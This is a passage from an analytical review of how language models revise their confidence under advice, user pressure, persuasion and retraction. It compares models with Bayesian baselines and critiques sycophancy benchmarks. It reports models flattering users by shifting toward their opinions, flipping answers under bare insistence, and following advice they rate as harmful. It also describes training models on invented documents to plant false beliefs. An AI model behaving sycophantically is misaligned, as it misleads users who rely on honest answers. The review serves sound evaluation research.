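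A ratio can also differ from 1 when the model has weighed the message correctly. Suppose a model starts at 80% and gives exactly the right weight to an adviser with 70% accuracy, but carries over only 80% of its starting log-odds. Its ratio will be 1.33 if the adviser disagrees and 0.67 if the adviser agrees. The model will seem to overreact to disagreement and underreact to agreement, although its only error is giving too little weight to its starting estimate. Asking the question again without any advice would reveal this error.

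### Advice with a stated accuracy

Kumaran and colleagues measured this ratio over two turns, using the latitude questions and the fictional adviser. In the first turn, the model chose a latitude, and the researchers calculated its confidence from its token probabilities, rescaled to match how often it was right. In the second, the model saw the question again, with either its own answer or "xx" in its place. The adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and had a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%, in steps of ten points.

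This makes 36 conditions, and the main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each. Leaving the first answer out of the prompt hides it from the model, whereas hiding it from people would be impossible because they remember what they said.

The researchers compared each final confidence with that of an ideal observer, who uses Bayes' rule to combine the model's initial confidence with the adviser's stated accuracy. When Gemma 3 12B's own answer was hidden from it, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's after opposing advice and 1.10 times as far after supporting advice.

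| | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio after opposing advice, own answer hidden | 2.58 | 3.40 | 2.44 |
| Ratio after supporting advice, own answer hidden | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| Changed answer after opposing advice, own answer hidden | 85.0% | 73.8% | 87.9% |
| Changed answer after opposing advice, own answer shown | 39.2% | 39.2% | 83.8% |
| Confidence relative to ideal, no advice, own answer hidden | 0 points | −8 points | −15 points |
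| Confidence relative to ideal, no advice, own answer shown | +21 points | +14 points | +14 points |
| Confidence relative to ideal, opposing advice, own answer shown | +9 points | +1 point | −25 points |

In the fifth row, the adviser gave no answer and the model couldn't see its own, so confidence should not have changed. Gemma 3 12B's average confidence didn't change, but the other two models' fell by 8 and 15 points. The first-row ratios for those two models don't subtract this fall, so they probably overstate the effect of the advice itself. The figure of 2.58 for Gemma 3 12B doesn't have this problem.

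Gemma 3 12B also changed its answer too readily. An ideal observer switches when the adviser's accuracy is higher than their own confidence, so an adviser who is right 60% of the time should reverse only answers held with less than 60% confidence. With its answer hidden, the model switched more often than not at confidences up to 77% for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 92% for one with 60%, and 96% for one with 70%. It therefore treated an adviser who was right half the time roughly like one who was right 77% of the time.

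These thresholds suggest that the over-reaction has two parts. The first is the apparent weight of a contradiction that contained no evidence, which is 1.21 in log-odds (77%). The second is an excessive response to the adviser's stated accuracy. Raising it from 50% to 60% added another 1.23, when it should have added 0.41. The ratio can describe only the second part, because an adviser with 50% accuracy warrants no shift.

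Showing the model its own answer had the opposite effect. Without any advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence ended up 21 points too high, although it had received no new information. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that the displayed answer came from another language model. The model then changed the answer about as often as when they hid it, so it appears to favour its own answers because they are its own.

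In an ordinary conversation, the model can always see its earlier answers, so both effects occur. Gemma 3 27B gives too much weight both to contradiction and to its own earlier answer, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. When it received opposing advice with its own answer visible, its confidence was on average within one point of the ideal. Anyone who tested only that condition would wrongly conclude that it weighs advice almost perfectly. For GPT-4o, the over-reaction to contradiction was much stronger than the other effect, and confidence ended 25 points too low.

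### The same update on two scales

These ratios are calculated from probabilities and would be different in log-odds. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's initial odds are 4 to 1, and the disagreement multiplies them by 3/7, which gives 1.71 to 1, or 63%. The warranted shift is −0.17. A shift 2.58 times as large would be −0.43, which would take the model to 37%.

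In log-odds, the model has gone from 1.39 to −0.55, a shift of −1.94. The warranted shift was −0.85, so the ratio is 2.3.

How much the ratio differs between probability and log-odds depends on the model's starting probability. With the same adviser, a ratio of 2.58 in probability equals a ratio of 1.9 in log-odds for a model that starts at 95%, and 3.7 for one that starts at 60%. From 50%, moving by 2.58 times the warranted update would take the probability below zero. A model therefore can't have a ratio of 2.58 in probability from every starting point, though it could have a constant ratio in log-odds, so any reported ratio needs to come with its scale.

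The choice of scale also affects the most striking result, that models over-react to opposition but barely over-react to support. From 80%, a supporting adviser with 70% accuracy warrants a rise to 90%. Even a model that jumped to 100%, the maximum, would move only 1.9 times as far as warranted. If a model over-reacted by a factor of 2.3 in log-odds in both directions, its ratios in probability would be 2.58 for opposition and 1.60 for support. The measured ratio for support was 1.10, so the asymmetry is probably real but smaller than the published ratios suggest.

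All of these models are out of date. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemma 3 from early 2025. The researchers also tested o1-preview, which changed its answer after opposing advice 82% of the time when its own answer was hidden and 36% when it was shown. They couldn't calculate a ratio for it because they couldn't obtain its token probabilities.

Igoe and colleagues provide the closest evidence for newer models. They found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol updated too much when they read experimental results. Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) by attributing wrong answers to a source with a stated record of accuracy. The models adopted more of the wrong answers as the stated accuracy rose. Models should give more weight to a more accurate source, but the study counted changed answers and had no ideal observer for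 comparison, so it doesn't show whether the models moved too far.

### When the speaker is the user

The latitude experiment attributed all its advice to another language model, so it can't show whether advice has a different effect when it comes from the user. Atwell and colleagues designed BASIL, their Bayesian test of sycophancy, to isolate the user's influence. They asked models to predict how conversations would end, and to judge whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. *The AI industry has a problem*, a Northeastern University article about an earlier version of the work, gives the example of someone who decides not to attend a close friend's wedding in another state.

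The model gave a probability under three conditions. The first presented evidence without anyone's opinion. The second added that a named third party expected a particular outcome, and the third attributed that expectation to the user instead. The difference in probability between the first two conditions is the effect of adding an opinion, and the difference between the last two is the effect of attributing it to the user.

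The user effect ranged from 0.069 in log-odds for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.163 for Llama 3.2 1B. Starting from 50%, the first would take a model to 52% and the second to 76%. Separating the two effects matters most for GPT-4o-mini. Its log-odds moved 0.323 for the third person and only another 0.075 for the user. In a test without the third person, the whole shift would have looked like sycophancy.

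With five readings instead of one, the figure for Llama 3.2 1B fell to 0.350, but the user effect was still positive in every model. Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models, which followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

Using a stranger as the baseline assumes that the user is no better informed than the stranger. That is reasonable for predicting how someone else's conversation will end, but less reasonable when the user is describing their own life. The comparison also doesn't show whether the models gave the stranger's opinion the right weight.

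BASIL's second measure is the error between the model's answer and the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own probabilities. Sycophancy lowered this error where a model had reacted too little to the evidence. Suppose Bayes' rule gives 60% but the model answers 50%. If the user's opinion then pushes it to 58%, the error shrinks from 10 points to 2. If the model had answered 65%, the same 8-point push would have taken it to 73% and raised the error from 5 points to 13.

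For GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion reduced the error by 0.104 in cases of under-reaction and increased it by 0.097 in cases of over-reaction. These effects nearly cancelled, so the change over all cases was only −0.012. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because the opinion raised the probability in the cases studied, and raising an answer that is already too high must increase its error.

Atwell and colleagues call the improvement a "compensatory distortion" because the model gets closer to the right answer for the wrong reason. But their target is the same in all three conditions, so the opinion has no effect on it. This fits poorly with their argument that an opinion is evidence.

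### Training for consistency

The researchers also tried to train Llama 3.2 1B to follow Bayes' rule. One method, BayesSFT, fine-tuned it on the 600 answers that were most consistent with its own probabilities. The other, BayesDPO, trained it to prefer the more consistent answer in each pair. Both reduced the error in all three conditions.

The effect on sycophancy was mixed. BayesSFT cut the user effect from 1.163 to 0.120, but the shift after a third person's opinion rose from −0.042 to 0.657. The model had mostly learned to react to a third person much as it reacted to the user. Its total shift fell from 1.161 to 0.776 in single readings but rose from 0.505 to 0.774 with five readings. BayesDPO lowered the total shift in both cases, to 0.696 in single readings and 0.344 with five.

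The training data gave the model the same target with and without an opinion, so ideally both effects would have disappeared. These results also come from a single one-billion-parameter model. Most of the other models in the study are small or superseded too, and the newest is Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025.

### Whose likelihoods?

One objection to BASIL is that it relies on the model's own likelihoods, so a model can be perfectly consistent and still badly wrong if those likelihoods are inaccurate.

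A model's estimates of how strongly evidence supports a claim may be unreliable, beyond the noise in any stated probability. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that when a model was asked directly for the log-likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence, its answers were too large and often had the wrong sign. A wrong sign means the model treated evidence for a claim as evidence against it, or the reverse.

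Extreme likelihoods cause another problem. If a model assigns zero probability to the evidence when the claim is false, Bayes' rule gives 100% whatever the starting probability. Even an answer of 99% then counts as an under-reaction, although the mistake is more likely to be in the model's likelihoods. This problem seems to have affected *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), which uses the same kind of baseline. In its questions about men, nearly all of Claude's answers fell just below a calculated value of 100%.

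Atwell and colleagues reply that their standard is coherence, not truth. Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a belief, whether or not it was accurate to begin with. The test can therefore also cover moral questions, which have no agreed answer to check against.

The reply supports the claim that the model's stated probabilities are inconsistent with each other, but the inconsistency doesn't show which of them is wrong. Likelihoods from outside the model are needed to show that it over-reacted to the evidence rather than misjudged it.

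To calculate a warranted update, researchers need to know how strong the evidence is. They can get this from an adviser's stated accuracy, if the model believes it, or from games. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a model tries to work out which type of opponent it faces. Each type chooses its moves with fixed probabilities, so the researchers know exactly how much evidence each move provides.

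Researchers can also detect over-reaction without likelihoods. If a model follows Bayes' rule, the expected change in its probability p is always zero. Averaged over many cases, the sum of the squared changes in p must therefore equal the fall in p(1 − p), which measures the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a model goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50% and then to 80% again. The squared changes add up to 0.27, but the uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. One such case could be chance, but if the squared changes also exceed the fall in uncertainty when averaged over many cases, the model is over-reacting.

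*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied a test based on belief movement to models that chose which biochemical candidates to try next. The models had gained little from background information, possibly because they relied too heavily on it and ignored the new data, or because they over-reacted to the data. The movement of their beliefs ruled out the first explanation.

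### Unreliable and self-interested speakers

How far an opinion should move a model depends on how far it can trust the speaker. Li and colleagues give the formula for a simple case. A source says that a coin lands heads with probability s. If the source is right with probability r, and what it says is otherwise worthless, the probability that the next toss lands heads is

r × s + (1 − r) / 2

If the source says 90% and is right 70% of the time, the answer is 78%.

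Later evidence should change the listener's trust in the source as well as the estimate. If the coin lands heads in only five of the next ten tosses, the probability that the source was right falls from 70% to about 4%, and the estimate for the next toss falls to 51%. A listener who trusted the source completely would still say 90%.

When a prompt makes clear how reliable each speaker is, models respond in the right direction. Shapira and colleagues had the user and an outside source support two different wrong answers. When the models changed their answer, they sided more often with whichever of the two looked more trustworthy, often by a large margin.

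Models do worse when they have to judge reliability for themselves. Basta and colleagues had users cite a textbook without reporting what it said. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so the citation should, if anything, have helped the models tell the two apart. Compared with plain disagreement, the citation made five of the seven models give way more readily and made four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The two GPT-6 models, Luna and Luna Pro, were the best at making this distinction, but they too gave way more readily to a citation.

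People also have trouble with signals of this kind. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants adjusted for habitual overconfidence in advisers, but much less than they should have.

A self-interested speaker may know the truth and still recommend something else. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which models accounted well for speakers' incentives in controlled settings, but less well with realistic material such as online advertising. Robinson and colleagues' own experiment tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw.

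GPT-5 acted as an adviser that had the right answer and gave either helpful or malicious suggestions. The models were told only that the suggestions came from an outside adviser. On their own, they solved about 71% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised that rate by 20 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 41.

Some movement toward an unknown adviser is reasonable, because most advisers aren't malicious. But the models had good reason to reject the malicious suggestions here. When the researchers asked them to rate the suggested actions from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal), malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The models could tell good advice from bad when asked, but often didn't use that judgment when they acted. The experiment measured actions, so it gives no ratio, but a model that follows advice it rates as harmful has given the adviser too much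 weight.

The researchers then built a system that makes this judgment explicit. It asks the model in separate contexts for its own choice and for a rating of the suggested action. It starts with a trust score of 0.5 for the adviser, adjusts the score according to the rating, and follows the adviser only if the score exceeds the model's own success rate. The system raised success under malicious advice by 36 points but lowered it under helpful advice by 17.

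The loss comes from its formula for trust, which gives 0.5 + 0.25v² after a single suggestion with a positive rating v. A model that succeeds 70% of the time on its own will therefore follow its first suggestion only if it rates that suggestion above 0.89, far higher than the average rating for helpful advice. In two of the three kinds of task, the model makes only one decision, so a good adviser has no chance to earn more trust.

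## How the shift varies with distance, repetition and time

A single coefficient can describe a model's response only if the shift in log-odds is proportional to the size of the argument and doesn't depend on the conversation's history. The second condition means that an argument has the same effect early and late in a conversation, and that withdrawing it undoes that effect. An ideal reasoner meets both conditions when argument size is measured by the log-likelihood ratio. Language models often violate both in the units that experiments use, although an ideal reasoner would also show some of these violations in those units.

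### Distance from the model's own view

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested how the shift in a model's answer depends on the distance between that answer and the position a user argues for. Eight models answered 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). The researchers then showed each dilemma again, with the model's earlier answer and an argument for a position one to six steps away on the other side of the scale. They calculated the average answer from the model's token probabilities, or from 20 repeated answers for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

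If the response were proportional to distance, a model would close the same share of the gap every time. Most models didn't.

| Model | Gap closed, 1–2 steps | Gap closed, 4–6 steps | Breakpoint in steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 7% | 3.6 (2.2–4.4) |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 20% | 2.3 (2.0–4.7) |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 13% | 4.5 (3.2–4.9) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 24% | unclear |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 50% | 21% | unclear |
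| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 12% | 4.1 (3.4–4.4) |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 40% | 38% | unclear |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 28% | 3.5 (3.0–4.0) |

In the first six models, the share of the gap closed fell from 31–50% for near positions to 7–24% for distant ones, a statistically significant drop in all but Qwen-3.7-Max. A more distant position can therefore produce a smaller total shift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 46% of a two-step gap, moving 0.92 steps, but only 12% of a five-step gap, moving 0.60 steps. Qwen-2.5 closed about the same share at any distance, and DeepSeek-V3.2 responded more to distant positions than to near ones.

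The breakpoints come from a different measure, the rise in the probability of the exact position argued for. Wang and Koch fitted two straight lines to this rise, and the breakpoint is the distance at which the lines meet. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rise was nearly zero at four steps or more, although the model's average answer still moved 12% of the way toward that position. Wang and Koch conclude that newer models accept a wider range of views before they start resisting. The evidence for this is thin, because only two of the four newest models have a clear breakpoint, and their intervals overlap those of older models.

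Distant positions may just be harder to argue for, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit, without telling it the distances. Adjusting for these ratings and for the arguments' length and emotional tone changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%. The researchers also rewrote the arguments for 20 dilemmas five times, and the effect kept its direction in 19 of 20 tests. However, when they reworded a sample of the dilemmas, models gave the same most likely answer to all three versions in only 50% to 75% of cases, so the starting point of the measurement is unstable.

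The pattern didn't hold for facts. Four models received arguments against 17 simple facts they already got right, and three showed no significant effect of distance. In the fourth, GPT-5.4-mini, the probability of the position argued for rose more for distant positions than for near ones. Wang and Koch take this to mean that the distance effect is specific to moral judgement. But Qwen-3.7-Max's answers to the factual questions didn't move, so they can't show whether distance matters. A fairer test would use factual claims to which the model gives a middling probability, such as the bridge claim at 70%, with users who say the probability should be 60%, 40% or 10%.

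Models that discount distant views are not necessarily making a mistake, because a distant view can be a sign of an unreliable speaker. Wang and Koch are therefore too quick to argue that closeness is not a form of evidence and that these models are copying a human bias. Suppose a listener thinks the best answer is probably within about a step of their own. There is an 80% chance that the speaker is careful and typically misses the best answer by about a step, and a 20% chance that the speaker's answer is unrelated to the best one and could be almost anywhere. If these are normal distributions with standard deviations of one, one and five steps respectively, then by Bayes' rule the listener should close 42% of a two-step gap but only 13% of a four-step gap. These figures happen to be close to those in the table, but they don't show that the models reasoned this way, and the models also had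 arguments to judge on their merits.

### More examples and more voices

Another way to make an argument larger is to add more of the same. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* showed models up to 128 yes-or-no questions, each with the answer that a certain character would give, such as someone who thinks life has no meaning. It then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question in the same way. The formula it fitted is

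log-odds after N examples = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

where b is the log-odds without any examples and γ sets the strength of the effect. The number α determines how quickly further examples lose their force. If α is 0, every example adds the same amount. If α is 0.5, the shift grows with the square root of the number of examples.

The formula starts from a reasoner who compares two fixed possibilities, "the answers follow this character" and "they don't". Each matching answer would then add the same amount to the log-odds. But earlier studies had found that a model's surprise at the nth example falls roughly in proportion to 1/n^α, and summing this over N examples gives a total that grows with N^(1 − α). Researchers therefore based the exponent on observed model behavior rather than deriving it from how models work.

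With α at 0.5, γ at 1 and a start at −4 (numbers chosen only for illustration), the formula gives these probabilities:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

The probability follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then rapidly, then little again. In log-odds, the effect per example shrinks throughout, from 0.5 for each of the first four examples to 0.07 for each of the last 28. A coefficient estimated from the first four examples would be about seven times too large for the last 28.

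For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average probabilities, and the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B were about the same. The experiment also varied a second influence, a direct change to the model's internal activations, and the researchers tested the formula on strengths of that change that they hadn't used to fit it. But the fit had used every number of examples, so the correlation doesn't show that the formula can predict the effect of 128 examples from the effect of ten. For characters whose answers the models were already inclined to give, the correlation was 0.87.

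The study doesn't state the fitted value of α, so readers can't tell how close the curve is to the square-root law for large orders in markets. A match would prove little, because many unrelated processes produce curves that flatten. Under Bayes' rule, for example, N heads in a row from a coin of unknown bias should give the next head log-odds of ln(N + 1). That is 0.69 after one head, 1.39 after three and 2.08 after seven, so each further step of 0.69 takes twice as many heads as the last. Explanations of the market law rely on how other traders respond to a price, and a conversation has no other traders. Varying the examples could distinguish some of these causes. If the curve flattens because examples repeat each other, it should flatten less when they are more varied.

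How the shift grows with repetition matters a great deal when users persist. If each "you're wrong" lowers the log-odds by 0.1, it takes 23 repetitions to bring a probability from 70% to below 20%. If the first has the same effect but the total shift grows with the square root of the number of repetitions, it takes about 500. The examples in this study were all different, so it doesn't show which pattern is closer to what happens when a user keeps repeating the same objection.

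Adding speakers gave less regular results than adding examples. In another of Wang and Koch's experiments, a model answered a dilemma, read arguments from three other copies of itself whose positions the researchers had assigned, and answered again. For Phi-4, the probability of its first answer changed by +0.25 with no opponents among the three, +0.18 with one, −0.09 with two and −0.36 with three. The first opponent thus had a small effect, and the second and third each lowered the result by 0.27. For GPT-4o, the probability of its first answer rose by 0.13 with no opponents, rose by 0.27 with two, and fell by 0.15 with three. A coefficient per opposing speaker would therefore describe Phi-4 reasonably well but would hardly fit GPT-4o. Like GPT-4o, four of the other five models held on to their first answer when two of the three speakers opposed it, while the small Qwen-2.5 did not.

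### Long conversations and long texts

In ordinary use, people usually talk with a model at length rather than send it a series of matched examples. Geng and colleagues had one model try to change another's mind over ten rounds with a particular technique, such as presenting facts, appealing to values or encouraging empathy. When the persuader used facts, GPT-5 switched sides on 72.7% of questions about moral dilemmas and safety, compared with 27.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers paired models from different developers, so the two may not have faced equally persuasive opponents.

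These percentages count changed answers, but the technique that changes the most answers doesn't always move agreement the furthest. The researchers also asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Facts, the technique that changed the most answers in GPT-5, moved its agreement by 29.4 points on average. Appeals to values changed fewer answers (60.8%) but moved agreement by 35.6 points.

GPT-5's actions changed less than its stated views. The researchers gave models tasks in which each possible action implied one side of the question, and had another model judge which side the chosen action was on. Under factual persuasion, GPT-5's actions switched sides 43.3% of the time. Its stated views settled early in the ten rounds, while its actions kept changing as the conversation went on. So a coefficient for stated probabilities could be stable after a few messages while the model's behaviour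 was still changing.

Actions can also change more than stated views. After reading long political texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13.0% of its stated views and 25.6% of its actions. Part of this difference may be noise, since actions could vary more than stated views between runs even without any reading.

The effect of reading is also hard to trace to particular arguments. For some of the texts, the researchers blacked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. Grok 4 still changed its answer on 90% of questions after reading the conservative texts, the same share as with the full texts. The measure of closeness may have missed relevant passages, such as a story that makes a point without naming the topic. But if the result is right, much of the shift came from the general slant of the text, so dividing the shift by the number of relevant arguments would make little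 sense.

### What happens when the push ends

The counterpart of a market's resilience is a model's recovery, the share of the original shift that later disappears:

recovery = 1 − (later log-odds − starting log-odds) / (log-odds after the push − starting log-odds)

A recovery of 0 means the whole shift remains, 1 means the model's stated probability has returned to its starting value, and a number above 1 means it has moved past that value. These interpretations apply once the experimenter has subtracted the drift in a control conversation.

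The right amount of recovery depends on what comes next. If unrelated text follows, a shift justified by real evidence should remain, because the new text doesn't make that evidence less informative. A shift caused by mere insistence should disappear. If the user retracts the argument, recovery should be 1. In a new conversation, recovery is complete unless the model has stored notes.

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuaded models return to their original answers after unrelated text. They asked models to choose a side on controversial topics, tried to persuade them of the other side, and asked again. After eight unrelated questions and answers, they asked a third time. GPT-4.1 nano changed its answer after persuasion in 85% to 91% of cases, depending on the tactic, and about a quarter of the changed answers later reverted. Between 6% and 13% of changed answers reverted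 in Mistral Nemo 12B, and fewer than 1% did in Llama 3.1 8B.

The baseline makes it hard to tell whether these results show low resilience. In the condition with no persuasion tactic, GPT-4.1 nano changed its answer 80% of the time, and 36% of those changes later reverted. Llama 3.1 8B made lasting changes more often without a tactic (87%) than with one (66% to 81%). Much of the movement must therefore have come from something other than the persuasion. A model that answered at random would also appear to be persuaded half the time and to recover in half of those cases. Probabilities from repeated readings would separate such noise from recovery, which a single choice between two sides can't do.

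Jeong and colleagues also tested whether persuasion affects later work on an unrelated subject. After the attempt to persuade it, GPT-4.1 nano researched a topic on the web or wrote code. It spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more sites than after a neutral conversation with the same structure. They call this "persuasion propagation".

| Average time on the task | No earlier conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
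|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 83 s | 61 s | 96 s |
| Coding | 21 s | 51 s | 25 s |

On both tasks, the persuasive conversation left the model closer to how it worked with no earlier conversation than the neutral one did. Web research also changed in much the same way whether or not the model had changed its mind. In a separate test, the researchers told the model that it believed a claim, and it made fewer searches than when they told it that it disbelieved the claim (3.2 against 4.4). Persuasion increased searching and direct instruction reduced it, which would be unexpected if adopting a view had a consistent effect on later work. So the study shows that earlier text affects later work, but not that a changed belief does. It also shows that a neutral conversation can itself have a large effect, which matters when using one as a control.

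### Beliefs that survive into a new conversation

Only a change to the model itself, or to what it stores, lasts beyond the conversation. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used three methods to put false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, for example that cakes bake at 450°F, and tested how firmly the model held them. The first method was a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation. The second edited specific parts of the model's network. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true.

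The researchers then challenged the model in three ways. They told it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact for four turns. Under these challenges, the model often abandoned facts from the instruction. It kept most facts from the invented documents, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude by citing details from those documents. In a similar test on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for longer made no consistent difference.

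Two models can therefore start with the same answer about cakes but need very different amounts of argument to change it, depending on whether the answer came from an instruction or from training. The instruction's effect resembles temporary impact in a market, while the training's effect resembles permanent impact. The instructed model had also learned the true temperature in its original training, so it returned to its usual view when it gave up the false one.

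Beliefs instilled by training were generally less robust when the false fact was blatant than when it was plausible. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law to solve physics problems but could still recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The tests count how often the model's answers fit the false fact, so they can rank methods by how firmly they instil a belief but don't give a shift in log-odds per argument.

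### Retraction and the round trip

An experiment by Wang and Koch comes close to testing whether a model returns to its original answer after a retraction. They planted a position that the model had not chosen, for example by telling it that this had been its previous answer. GPT-4o adopted the position 91% of the time when told it was its own and 17% when told it was another AI's. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 13% and 8%. Whenever a model adopted the planted position, the researchers gave it an argument for its original answer. Seven of the eight models still preferred the planted position in 26% to 47% of these cases, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%.

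The test measures how a model weighs a planted position against a counterargument when it sees both at once. Each counterargument came in a separate request that repeated the planted position, so the model had no record of having adopted it. Nobody retracted anything either. The design therefore doesn't support Wang and Koch's interpretation of the result as a commitment effect, in which a model defends a view because it adopted that view a round earlier.

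*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) uses retractions. In its simplest task, a model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right choice, because it has the highest score.

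All ten open models in the study got the first question right. After the retraction, they were right 93.1% of the time on average when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Writing a short explanation first raised the second figure to 74.5%. An instruction to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding 8.6 points in the five models that received it. Models often seem to treat the withdrawal of a reason for B as a reason against B, and so move past their starting point instead of returning to it. But the study can't show this directly, because it records answers and never asks the model to choose before mentioning the priority.

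A full round-trip test would start with that missing reading. The experimenter asks for a probability, gives an argument, asks again, retracts exactly that argument, and asks a third time. With the bridge claim, it could go like this:

| Stage | Ideal reasoner | A model that only partly returns |
|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | 70% | 70% |
| User reports that a 1900 guidebook omits the bridge | 44% | 44% |
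| User explains that the guidebook was for another town | 70% | 55% |

The second model started at log-odds of 0.85 and ended at 0.20, so a shift of 0.65 remained from the original 1.10, a recovery of 41%.

The retraction mustn't add evidence of its own. If the user admits to inventing the guidebook, the admission is evidence that the user's other statements are unreliable, and perhaps that real evidence against the claim was hard to find. An honest mix-up between two towns is a better reason to give. Models tend to stick to their previous answers when those are visible in the conversation, so the experimenter should take each reading in a separate copy that doesn't include the earlier readings.

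If the probability does not return to its earlier value after the retraction, it depends on the path of the conversation as well as on the evidence that still stands. No coefficient for single arguments could then predict the final probability. The model might not treat the retraction as true, or the withdrawn text might still influence it simply by being there, and this result alone would not distinguish the two. A comparison with a conversation in which the user mentions the guidebook and the mix-up in the same sentence would help separate them. If the probability falls just as far there, the lingering text is the more likely cause.

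If a model's probability doesn't fully return to its starting value after a user retracts an argument, the user could move the model by making arguments and then retracting them. If three different arguments each left a shift of 0.65 in log-odds against a claim after being retracted, and these shifts added up, the model's probability for the claim would fall from 70% to 25% with no evidence left against it.

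How a user splits up an argument could also affect the size of the shift. Suppose a model's shift grows with the square root of the evidence in each message. Three equal pieces of evidence sent separately would move it three units, but one message retracting all three would move it back only 1.7. An experimenter can test for this by presenting the guidebook, a map and a newspaper report one at a time, then withdrawing all three in one message.

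## What sycophancy tests record, and what they leave out

A round-trip test needs a probability at every stage. Most sycophancy tests record something simpler, namely whether the model's answer changed.

The first large test, by Perez and colleagues in 2022, used questions written by language models and found that models shift toward the views a user expresses. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues documented four behaviors in the major assistants: slanting feedback to suit the user, revising answers when challenged, conforming to the user's suggestions and repeating the user's mistakes. To look for a cause, they also examined the human comparisons used to train the models. *PARROT*, by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, reports that they found matching the user's beliefs raised a response's chance of winning a comparison by about 6%. A 2024 experiment called FlipFlop asked ten models to reconsider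 their answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that simply asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of the answers.

Whether a model's answer flips depends on both its starting probability and how far that probability moves. A model that goes from 55% to 45% flips after a shift of only 0.40 in log-odds, while one that goes from 99% to 55% doesn't flip despite a shift of 4.39. A flip rate therefore doesn't separate a model's initial confidence from how easily its probabilities move.

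### Counting turns and flips

To measure how long models hold out, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, built SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 conversations with five turns each. GPT-4o judges whether each reply still takes the position it should. If y(t) is 1 when reply t does so and 0 when it doesn't, the two scores are

turn of flip = average number of replies before the first with y(t) = 0

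number of flips = average of Σ |y(t) − y(t − 1)|

where the sum runs from the second reply to the fifth.

In 100 of the conversations, the researchers gave the model one side of a debate and sent the same objection four times: "I do not agree with your argument", plus a request for a short response. The objection offers no counterargument, so it is nearly pure pressure. On average, Qwen 2.5 7B held its side for 0.83 replies and flipped 2.63 times, while the 72B version held its side for 4.90 replies and flipped 0.02 times.

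An average below one means that, in at least 17% of debates, the small model wasn't on its assigned side even in its first reply, before any objection. It also changed sides more often than chance would predict. A model that chose its side by coin toss for every reply would hold its assigned side for 0.97 replies on average and change sides twice. The wording of the objections may explain the frequent changes. Once the model has adopted the user's side, the next "I do not agree with your argument" is an objection to its new position, and a model that gives way to every objection will switch back. A model that returns to its original side may therefore be giving way again rather than recovering its earlier position.

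Four of the 11 models in the debates scored at least 4.85 out of 5, so five turns were too few to tell them apart. The debates also test obedience more than belief, because each model was instructed to defend a particular side. A model can break that instruction without changing the probability it would give the claim.

In the other two settings, stereotypes and false assumptions, the simulated user mixes insistence with personal experience and, for stereotypes, news reports or studies. Some of this would be evidence if it were true. If a model changes its answer after the user cites a study, it could be responding to the study or to the earlier pressure. Hong and colleagues did check whether models that accepted a false assumption didn't know it was false. When asked directly, models recognised between 51% and 75% of those assumptions as false, so ignorance may explain many of the remaining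 failures.

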